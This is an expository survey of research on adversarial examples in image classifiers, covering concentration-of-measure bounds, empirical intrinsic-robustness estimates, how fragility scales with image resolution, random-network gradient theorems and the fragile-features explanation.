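This result depends on the separate test digits. Without them, the set could consist of just 1% of the digits, chosen individually as isolated points. Other digits might be far from these points, but a new digit would almost never coincide with one, so the set's true measure would be close to zero.

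The distance to a half-space also depends on its direction. Data on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but about 100 of the 784 principal components account for most of the variation in MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues pointed a half-space in a direction of low variation. It held only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the half-space was 0.084.

An ordinary convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples had twice the test error, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. Both distances come from attacks that can miss the nearest error, and Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance for Madry's network to be somewhat smaller. Even so, the spread of the digits did not force the ordinary network's errors to be as close as they were.

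The half-space rules out a theorem like the one for the sphere that covers all possible error sets of MNIST classifiers. But it is not the error set of any trained network, so a theorem that also assumed something about the boundaries networks learn could still hold.

### Estimating concentration from samples

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of check into a general method. For an error rate δ and a distance ε, they estimate the smallest share of images that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share δ of the images. The remaining share is the highest robust accuracy possible for any classifier with an error rate of at least δ, which they call the intrinsic robustness of the data.

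Nobody can search all possible sets, and a sample cannot give reliable measures for all of them, as the isolated digits show. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search a restricted family of sets. The family must be simple enough that the shares measured on a sample are close to the true shares for every set in it and for every expanded set. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the family grows richer and the sample grows fast enough with it.

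For the maximum distance, each candidate error set is everything outside a union of T boxes. The search finds the training images with the closest neighbours, groups them into T clusters and draws a box around each. For Euclidean distance, each candidate set is a union of T balls, which the search centres on training images one at a time. In both cases, a sample of T⁴ images is enough for convergence. The researchers also tried sets defined by neural networks, but these expanded much less on the training images than on new ones.

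Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Expanding a half-space under any of the usual distances gives another half-space, whose measure is easy to compute. Under the maximum distance, the best half-space is defined by a direction along which the images vary a lot but which does not combine too many pixels, because an attacker who can change every pixel can use each one in the combination to push an image across the boundary. To find such directions, they started from the principal components and raised the entries to various powers, which can shift the weight onto fewer pixels.

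They tested both methods on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the smallest possible expansion is known. For a set of measure 5% and a maximum distance of 1, that expansion covers 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37% and the older method 89.75%. Half-spaces are the exact worst case for this distribution, so the test favours the half-space method, but it also did much better on images.

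| Images and maximum distance | Share in the initial set | Share after expansion, boxes | Share after expansion, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | about 1.2% | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps of 255 | 5.1–5.7% | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 | 5.2–5.9% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 steps of 255 | 5.2–5.3% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

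The true minimum can be lower than these figures, because the best set may lie outside the family or the search may miss it. The minimum cannot be lower than the error rate, so for CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, the smallest expansion of a 5% set is between 5% and about 6.3%, apart from sampling error.

### The gap to trained networks

Madry's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of ordinary images and 52.96% under attacks of up to 8 steps. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that held 14.22% of the images and expanded to only 29.21%. Concentration therefore cannot explain the network's weakness, even with the cruder family of sets.

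On MNIST, most of the apparent limit on robustness came from the search method, since the half-space expands only from 1.25% to 1.75%. The best comparable set found by the boxes method had expanded to 8.28%. Attacks of up to 0.3 fooled Madry's network on 10.70% of digits, so the network had seemed close to the limit.

These sets are stronger evidence about geometry than about learning. Each set corresponds to a classifier that is wrong inside the set and right everywhere else. Building that classifier requires the true label of every image, and both groups of researchers note that there may be no learning algorithm that can find it.

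The results for the maximum distance are also weak evidence of whether photographs are spread out, because the cube itself has almost no concentration under that distance. If images filled the cube evenly, the smallest expansion of a 5.22% set by 8 steps would cover between 6.1% and 8.4%. The 6.28% for CIFAR-10 falls in that range, so random noise would have given a similar result. The MNIST result is more informative, because evenly spread images would give at least 6.8% at a distance of 0.3, compared with the measured 1.75%.

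Euclidean distance is a better test because evenly spread images concentrate strongly under it. The table compares the unions of balls that Mahloujifar and colleagues found with the minimum that the cube inequality would require if images were evenly spread.

| Images and Euclidean distance | Share in the set | Share after expansion | Minimum if images filled the cube evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 1.07% | 2.19% | 95% |
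| MNIST, 3.16 | 1.02% | 4.15% | over 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 5.16% | 5.53% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.49 | 5.14% | 5.83% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.98 | 5.12% | 6.56% | 79% |

Neither collection is nearly as spread out as the cube theorem's best case. Two classifiers could disagree on 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs while about 93% of the photographs have no disagreement within a distance of 0.98. On MNIST, the balls also expanded less than the half-space along the top principal component, which expanded to 9.73% at a distance of 3.16.

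### Error sets that a classifier might actually have

The search for a slowly expanding set ignores labels. It might return the brightest 5% of photographs, though a good classifier has no particular reason to misclassify exactly those. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* addresses this by measuring how uncertain the human labels are for each image. Leading classifiers tend to err on images with high label uncertainty, so the paper restricts the search to error sets in which that uncertainty is high.

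Removing candidates can only raise the smallest expansion, so this gives a stricter limit on robust accuracy. The researchers consider it more accurate for image classifiers. But the limit depends on an observed tendency of current classifiers as well as on the distribution of images, so a future classifier with its errors elsewhere could exceed it. The researchers also suggest letting classifiers abstain on images with uncertain labels, which might improve accuracy and robustness.

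### Repeating pixels changes nothing fundamental

Photographs that are not spread out at 32×32 pixels might be spread out at higher resolution, but Shafahi and colleagues prove that extra pixels alone do not have this effect. They enlarge each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. For b = 2, the images are 56×56 and have 3,136 coordinates instead of 784.

Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of the images in a class have an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε. Then, for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least the same share have one within bε. The converse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other.

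1. Take any classifier of enlarged digits. To classify an original digit, enlarge it and use that classifier.
2. Enlarging repeats each pixel's change b² times, so a change of length ε becomes one of length bε.
3. By assumption, changes of length ε fool the combined classifier on at least a share p of the class. Each of these changes, once enlarged, fools the classifier of enlarged digits.
4. For the converse, take any classifier of original digits. To classify an enlarged digit, average each block and use that classifier. Averaging turns a change of length bε into one of length at most ε, so whatever fools the combined classifier also fools the original one with a change of at most ε.

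Typical distances between digits also grow by a factor of b, so the unavoidable distance stays the same relative to them. Its mean squared error does not change. The same proof works for any collection of images.

Real high-resolution photographs contain new detail rather than repeated pixels, so the theorem does not show that their limits stay fixed. It does show that we cannot determine the limit from the number of pixels without knowing something about what they contain.

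CIFAR-10 and the 56×56 digits have almost the same number of coordinates (3,072 and 3,136) and the same number of classes, but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the data. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10, so its classes should be more spread out and have a lower peak density, which makes the cube bound stricter. This is plausible, but the experiment compares trained networks, not the limits themselves. Some CIFAR-10 sets expand slowly, which shows that a dataset can be much harder for networks without being close to a limit set by concentration.

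### A robust classifier needs a localised class

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) note that people recognise pictures robustly despite occasional mistakes. A robust classifier therefore apparently exists, so the data must have some property that allows it. Pal, Sulam and Vidal prove that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume.

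They call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, a different property. For example, the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube has strong concentration of measure under Euclidean distance but is not localised.

Let the inputs fill the unit ball in d dimensions, and let every data point be at least ε from the ball's surface. Suppose a classifier f gives the correct label at every point within ε of a random data point, except with probability δ. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ lies in a set with volume at most

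V · exp(−dε),

where V is the volume of the region to which f gives that class's label.

The proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which concerns sums of sets. The sum S + T of two sets consists of every point obtained by adding a point of S to a point of T. The inequality is

vol(S + T)^(1/d) ≥ vol(S)^(1/d) + vol(T)^(1/d).

1. The overall failure rate δ is a weighted average of the failure rates of the classes, so at least one class has a failure rate of at most δ.
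2. Let A be the region that f assigns to this class, and let A⁻ be the part of A that is more than ε from any other label. Every data point of the class on which f is robust lies in A⁻, so A⁻ holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Adding a ball of radius ε to A⁻ gives the ε-expansion of A⁻, which lies inside A, apart from boundary points of no volume. If B is the unit ball, Brunn–Minkowski therefore gives vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ vol(A⁻)^(1/d) + ε · vol(B)^(1/d).
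4. A lies inside B, so vol(B) is at least vol(A). Replacing vol(B) by vol(A) and rearranging gives vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · vol(A), which is at most exp(−dε) · vol(A).

In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, almost all of the class must fit into less than 10⁻¹³³ of its region's volume. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the points safely away from the surface of a high-dimensional region make up only a tiny part of its volume.

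Much of the localisation also comes from the assumption about the edge of the ball. Data that stay at least ε from the surface lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^d of the unit ball's volume, so every class is localised regardless of the classifier. The theorem adds to this by using V, the volume of one label's region, instead of the volume of the whole ball. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them, but the theorem adds nothing because the region labelled "dog" is the whole ball. Pal and colleagues use this example to explain why a robust classifier may imply only weak localisation.

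The cube bound gives a similar condition without assuming anything about the edge. If a classifier assigns a class's label to at most half of the cube and is robust on that class, nearly all of the class's probability must lie in a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). At a fixed mean squared error γ, ε² = γd, so the volume again shrinks exponentially with d.

### Separation is enough

Localisation alone does not make robustness possible, because all the classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Suppose each class has a set containing all but a share δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of its probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier is robust at distance ε on all but a share δ + γ of the data.

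The classifier gives a point a class's label if the point is within ε of that class's set and no other. Elsewhere it can give any label. If a data point x is in its own class's set and more than 2ε from all the others, the classifier correctly labels every point within ε of x, because each such point is within ε of the right set and more than ε from every wrong one.

This proof relies only on the separation between the sets, not on their volume. The concentric spheres, for example, allow a perfectly robust classifier even though each sphere on its own has strong concentration of measure.

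Pal and colleagues also construct a robust example on a single sphere. Class 1 lies within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of a fixed point P, and its density rises towards P so that the angle from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about it.

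A flat boundary along the edge of the cap separates the classes perfectly. A move of 0.01 can change the label of only 10% of class 1 and almost none of class 2. If class 1 were instead uniform over the same cap in 3,072 dimensions, all but a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge. The classifier and the cap are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how class 1 is distributed within the cap.

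The robustness in this example is still limited, since a move of 0.1 can change the label of every point in class 1. Localising both classes around opposite poles improves it. If the angle between a point and its class's pole is uniformly distributed between 0° and 90°, a move of 0.1 can change the label of only 6.4% of the points.

Pal and colleagues give a practical classifier for data that lie near several low-dimensional flat subspaces, one for each class. It reconstructs an image from selected training images and takes a majority vote over their labels. The label is guaranteed to stay the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, and this polyhedron can extend far in some directions. On MNIST, the classifier was about 97% accurate. Attacks confined to these polyhedra pushed a network with randomised smoothing below chance accuracy but could not change the new classifier's labels.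 That comparison favours the new classifier by design, and smoothing can certify some changes that leave the polyhedron.

### The volume of image classes at different resolutions

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised and whether this changes with resolution. They used three collections: VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of dish) and ResynthDB (AI-generated pictures, with the ten generators as classes). They reduced the originals to several sizes, which changed the number of coordinates but kept the content the same.

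For each class, they drew a box around its images, with sides along the principal components, and multiplied the side lengths to get the volume. They report the exponent λ for which

volume of the box = exp(−λd).

A positive λ means the box is smaller than the unit cube, and a constant positive λ means its volume shrinks exponentially with d. The table gives the average over classes and the same measurement for each collection as a whole.

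| Collection | λ for a class, 32×32 | λ for a class, 96×96 | λ for the whole collection, 32×32 | λ for the whole collection, 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

The geometric mean of the side lengths is exp(−λ). For an average VegSeed class, it falls from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96. Even at 32×32, the box's volume is only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. By comparison, a box drawn the same way around 30,000 evenly spread points would have sides of about 2.4, so λ would be about −0.9. Its sides would be longer than the cube's edges because the box is tilted.

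If a class lies entirely inside its box, its peak density is at least exp(λd), and the cube bound guarantees nothing until the mean squared error of the change exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed, this threshold is 0.25 at 32×32, which is more than the mean squared error of 0.17 between two random points in the cube. At 96×96 it is 0.93, close to the difference between a black image and a white one. The attacks in the same study typically needed a mean squared error between 0.000001 and 0.0001. If the measured volumes are even roughly right, the cube bound therefore guarantees nothing for changes this small.

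### Weak points of the measurement

A 96×96 image has 27,648 coordinates, and a box around fewer images than that has zero volume regardless of the class. Each VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so the researchers made 100 altered versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave about 30,000 images per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Altered versions of the same photograph resemble one another, and filtering and compression can remove fine detail, so the box may well be too thin in many directions.

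Even 30,000 independent images would barely be enough to estimate λ. When a sample is only slightly larger than the number of coordinates, some principal components have almost no variation in the sample, even if the data vary equally in every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, this raises λ by about 0.03 for 32×32 images and 0.4 for 96×96. This sampling effect explains only about a sixth of the rise for VegSeed, but it could be much larger with 300 original photographs instead of 30,000.

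The box includes large empty corners, so it overstates the volume needed to contain the sampled images. But it might also exclude new photographs of the same seeds, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured it only on the images that defined it. The earlier concentration estimates avoided this problem by checking each set on separate test images.

Most of the localisation also comes from what all the images have in common, such as similar values in neighbouring pixels, rather than from the classes. At 96×96, λ is 2.91 for a VegSeed class and 2.31 for the whole collection.

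λ can rise with resolution without robustness becoming easier. For example, enlarging digits by repeating their pixels confines the enlarged images to a set of zero volume, which makes λ infinite, but the unavoidable distance stays the same relative to typical distances. This is possible because a class can lose volume by becoming thinner in directions that don't affect its distance from other classes.

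The study did not measure that distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider class separation generally intractable to test for real images, because it concerns every image a class could produce, not just those in a collection. Certificates from randomised smoothing provide partial evidence. If a classifier certifies two photographs with different labels at a radius of 1, the photographs must be at least 2 apart. The smoothed ImageNet classifier that certified 37% of photographs at that radius therefore shows this much separation for about 37% of the data, apart from a small chance of false certificates. For the other 63%, the classes may be too close together, or the classifier may not be good enough.

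## Whether larger inputs make trained networks more fragile

The theorems set limits for every classifier, but real image classes occupy so little volume that these limits may be very loose for photographs. Trained networks could still become easier to fool as images gain pixels, for reasons specific to those networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for this using the collections whose volumes they had measured: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB).

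### Three collections at four resolutions

The researchers reduced every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used four architectures: the convolutional networks MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a transformer pretrained on captioned images. Each network used ordinary training, adversarial training, or one of two defences that clean the input first, by JPEG compression or by denoising. In total, they trained and tested 192 networks, each at a single resolution.

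The attack followed the network's gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. Each entry is for the most robust of the 16 networks at that resolution.

| Pixels a side | Coordinates | VegSeed, MSE in millionths | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
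| 64 | 12,288 | 667 | 315 | 71 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 100 | 149 | 38 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 74 | 87 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 43 | 57 | 3.3 |

From the smallest images to the largest, the required MSE fell 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for dishes and 22-fold for AI-generated pictures. It fell for every combination of architecture and defence on Food-30 and ResynthDB. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases.

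The lowest value, 0.05 millionths, is for the CLIP network with ordinary training on the largest ResynthDB pictures. It corresponds to an average change of about 0.06 brightness steps out of 255, which could be erased by rounding when the picture is saved as an ordinary image file.

The networks for larger images were generally more accurate on unaltered images, so they may still classify more images correctly overall if an attacker can make only very small changes.

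### Smaller changes per pixel, longer changes in total

Enlarging an image by repeating its pixels leaves the MSE of a perturbation unchanged, so scale alone does not explain an MSE that falls as inputs grow. But the total Euclidean distance can rise while the MSE falls, as it did for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30.

| Pixels a side | MSE in millionths | Typical change per value, in brightness steps | Euclidean distance | Share of the typical distance between random points |
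|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 316 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.4% |
| 128 | 149 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| 256 | 87 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.3% |
| 400 | 57 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.8% |

Simply enlarging the images from 64 to 400 pixels a side would have multiplied the Euclidean distance needed to fool this network by 6.25, to 12.3, but the distance rose only to 5.2. The network therefore became easier to fool relative to the size of its images, even though fooling it took a larger total change.

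On Food-30, the Euclidean distance rose from the smallest images to the largest for all 16 combinations. On ResynthDB, it rose for eight, stayed level for one and fell for seven. Those seven all used MobileNet or ResNet-50 networks, and they were the only cases in which fragility increased by both measures. For one of them, the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the distance fell from 0.80 to 0.32.

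These distances can be compared with the limits in the theorems. If images filled the cube evenly and no label took up more than half of it, at least 90% of images would be within 0.66 of a label change at any resolution. On the largest Food-30 images, an ordinary MobileNet needed a change of 0.46 to switch labels, which is within this limit, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 needed 5.2. Unless the attack missed label changes eight times closer, the limit for evenly spread images does not apply to these photographs, and the MobileNet's weakness comes from the network itself.

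### Forcing a chosen label

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the new label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that for spread-out data, the added difficulty of reaching a chosen label becomes negligible in high dimensions, even though the region with that label may be a small part of the space. They proved this by expanding a small set twice.

1. Suppose the target label's region fills at least a share V of the cube. Expanding it by slightly more than √(ln(1/V)/π) makes it cover more than half.
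2. Expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the cube, about the same as for an untargeted attack of size ε.
3. The first expansion does not depend on the number of coordinates d. At a fixed MSE of γ, however, ε is √(γd), so the first expansion becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total.

For a label that fills a thirtieth of the cube, the first expansion is 1.04. At an MSE of 0.0001, ε is 1.1 for images 64 pixels wide and 6.9 for images 400 pixels wide. Choosing the label adds the first expansion to ε, which multiplies the MSE in the guarantee by 3.8 for the small images and by 1.3 for the large ones.

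The table compares this with the measured ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE, averaged over target labels.

| Pixels a side | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Measured by Euclidean distance, the change needed to force a chosen label is 1.5 to 2 times as large as one that only has to alter the label, and up to 2.5 times as large for the hardest target label. No pair of original and target labels proved impossible. The ratio shrinks as resolution increases for seeds and dishes. For ResynthDB it is higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest, which the researchers attribute to numerical error in very small perturbations.

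The theorem cannot explain why such small perturbations change a network's output, because it assumes an upper bound on each class's density, and the measured volumes imply that any such bound grows exponentially with d. Trained networks behave somewhat as the theorem predicts, even though they do not meet its conditions.

### Gradients that grow with the image

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in the networks themselves. They point out that higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier.

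Their argument starts with a single unit that computes a weighted sum of d input values. Before training, engineers usually draw the weights at random with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the unit's output about the same size for any d. Suppose the variance is exactly 1/d and an attacker may change each input value by at most m.

- If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output moves by about m for any d.
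- If every change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up. A typical weight has size 0.8/√d, so the output moves by 0.8m√d. That is 88m for a 64-pixel colour image and 553m for a 400-pixel one.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that fragility would grow in proportion to the input dimension d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d because the weights shrink as d grows.

They proved that the same scaling holds at the start of training for almost any network of ReLU layers, including convolutional ones. A deep network has many paths from each input value to the output, but the usual starting weights exactly compensate for their number. The length of each output's gradient therefore does not depend on d, and the Euclidean distance to a label change should stay roughly constant as images grow. The MSE should then fall in proportion to 1/d, which is a 39-fold drop when images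 grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side.

The ordinary MobileNet on Food-30 comes close to this prediction. Its MSE fell 28-fold, while its Euclidean distance rose only from 0.39 to 0.46. MSE fell only 6-fold for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the same photographs, and 132-fold for the ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB. Gradient size at the start of training is therefore only part of the explanation. The theorem also does not formally cover networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNet-50.

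Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the effect of image size alone by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to changes of a fixed size in each pixel value. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient grew in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels.

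Shafahi and colleagues proved that copying pixels does not change the smallest unavoidable MSE, so this extra fragility must come from the networks or their training. Adversarial training reduced the effect, and strong enough adversarial training removed it, although accuracy began to fall at about that strength.

The researchers also shrank 256-pixel ImageNet photographs. Vulnerability again depended on image size, but adversarial training achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the smaller ones. More pixels can therefore help a network that learns to use them robustly.

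In the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiments, training made gradients smaller on the training images but larger on the test images, and the gap between the two widened with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial behaviour away from the training data.

### Small steps in random networks

Several theorems describe the network's role more precisely by assuming that its weights are random. In the simplest case, the output is a weighted sum of d inputs, the weights are independent normal draws with variance 1/d, and the label is the sign of the output. For any fixed input x of length √d, the output is a standard normal variable and the gradient has length about 1, so the median distance to a change of sign is about 0.67. In 3,072 dimensions, that is 1.2% of the length of x.

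The hard part is showing that a network with nonlinear layers behaves in nearly the same way. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows this most clearly. The sizes of the output and the gradient at x do not grow with d, and the gradient barely changes over distances much smaller than √d. A single step of fixed length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output. For ReLU units, a step in a direction that does not depend on x would also work.

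| Theorem | Random networks covered | How the attack moves |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, 2020 | ReLU layers, each much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | Two layers, with less than exponential width | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021 | Any fixed number of ReLU layers of roughly comparable width | One gradient step |
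| Montanari and Wu, 2022 | Any fixed depth and any large width, many kinds of unit | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham (2020) began the series with *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They show that the gradient stays above a fixed length throughout a ball around x, even though some ReLU units switch off. Following the gradient for a distance of order √(ln d) then changes the output by more than its original size.

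These theorems hold for any data distribution. Suppose that for each fixed input, the attack fails for at most one random network in 10,000. Averaged over networks, it then fails on at most one input in 10,000 from any distribution. So for at least 99% of networks, it fails on at most 1% of inputs. Daniely and Schacham stress that this is true even when some other classifier is robust. They consider such cases the most interesting, since people recognise images without being fooled in this way.

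Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, also found an exception in random networks whose number of layers grows fast enough with d. Such a network computes almost the same output for every input, so no small change flips the sign. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width by showing that the network needs to be nearly linear only along its gradient. They note that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are common but not why attackers find them easily. The gradient theorems explain both, at least in random networks.

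An untrained network's labels are meaningless, so these theorems concern changes in prediction rather than errors. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28, and found that moving an image by a few units was enough to change the predicted label for most digits. This result is consistent with the theory, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* cites evidence that near-linearity is not the whole explanation. Some adversarial examples occur where a network is far from linear, and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

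### Rotating the input instead of redrawing the network

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the results to convolutional networks with a shorter proof. The proof applies concentration of measure to the random weights instead of the data. The input x has several positions, each with a list of d numbers called channels. A rotation of d-dimensional space acts on x by rotating the list at every position in the same way.

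1. The first layer's random weights have the same distribution after any rotation. Drawing a random network and applying it to x is therefore equivalent to drawing a network, rotating x at random and applying the network to the rotated copy.
2. In one version of the theorem, each unit's response to −z is the negative of its response to z, so reversing the input reverses the output. If d is even, reversal is itself a rotation. The positive and negative outputs then have equal shares of the rotated copies, leaving aside outputs of exactly zero.
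3. The rotations of d-dimensional space have concentration of measure. A small expansion of either half therefore covers nearly all the rotated copies, and a random copy is close to both signs.
4. Undoing the rotation preserves distances, so the original x is also close to an input with the opposite sign.

The second version covers ReLU networks of fixed depth. The two signs may not be equally common in these networks, so the proof shows that each has a share of at least 1/ln d.

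In the first version, a move of at most 13/√(d − 2) times the length of x is enough with 99% probability. For a single position with 3,072 channels, that is 23% of the length. Here d is the number of channels, not pixels. A colour photograph has only three channels at each pixel, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for it at any resolution. The proof also doesn't show how to find the nearby input.

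### Predictive but fragile features

A third explanation is based on the patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and fragile if a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can remove or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, fragile or not.

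The researchers tested this by training networks on images that seem to have the wrong labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the image to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

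| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stronger evidence. Any feature visible to a person was consistently paired with the wrong class, so relying on it would have lowered accuracy on the true labels. The new network still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so the tiny perturbations must have contained information about the classes they imitated.

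In a second experiment, the researchers removed fragile features by rebuilding each training image to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 21.9% under attacks of size 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% accuracy on normal test images and 0% under the same attacks. The number of pixels and the training method were the same, so the change in robustness came from the training images.

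### Separating the explanations

Concentration of measure implies that certain nearby errors exist, but it does not explain why another network could learn about cats from images perturbed towards "cat". The relabelling experiment therefore supports fragile features as a cause in these networks, but it does not show that they are the only cause. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images, and the 2026 study *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also found attacks of both kinds.

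The geometric and fragile-feature explanations are also compatible. A fragile feature can be the direction in which a nearby error lies, while a theorem limits how far away that error can be. If no training method could do better than the limit for the actual data, that would be evidence that geometry was the binding constraint. But adversarial training and ordinary training on rebuilt images both produce more robust networks, which shows that ordinary networks are not at such a limit.

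Enlarging images by copying pixels tests the gradient-based explanation separately from the other two. Copying adds no new predictive patterns and leaves the unavoidable MSE unchanged, yet ordinary networks became more fragile. This suggests that the added fragility comes from their initial weights and training.

The 2026 resolution experiments cannot separate the explanations as cleanly, because lowering a photograph's resolution removes both coordinates and fine detail. The large fall for ResynthDB would fit the fragile-features explanation if networks identify an image generator by faint, fine-grained traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect may be stronger when classification relies on weaker cues.

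The CLIP networks resize every image to 224×224 before processing it, so the number of values entering the transformer never changes. The ordinary version's required MSE on Food-30 still fell from 4.0 to 0.6 millionths as the original images grew. Larger gradients from a larger input layer cannot explain this drop. More likely causes are the finer detail in the photographs and the attacker's freedom to alter more values before the resizing.

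Researchers could test this directly by enlarging the 64-pixel versions to 400 pixels and training new networks on them. If those networks were as fragile as the ones trained on real 400-pixel photographs, the number of coordinates would be enough to explain the fall in MSE. If they were much more robust, the fine detail would explain most of the fall.

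## When the second classifier is a person

Most worry about adversarial examples concerns disagreement between a network and a human viewer. Most photographs lie close to an image on which the two disagree, but photographs are not spread out enough for the two-classifier theorem to explain this. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different explanation, based on how many images a network classifies as, say, a cat.

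### The set of images a network calls a cat

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images in the cube for which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. Despite the name, this set need not be a manifold. They compare it with natural photographs of the class, which stand in for the images a person would confidently assign to that class.

They sample the network's set with a gradient search similar to PGD. The search starts from an image of static and raises the network's probability for the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until that probability exceeds 90%.

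From up to a million such samples they estimate the set's dimension in two ways. The first is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ's are the variances along the principal components. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. It gives little weight to minor directions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another hundred have a variance of 1, the ratio is only about 4.

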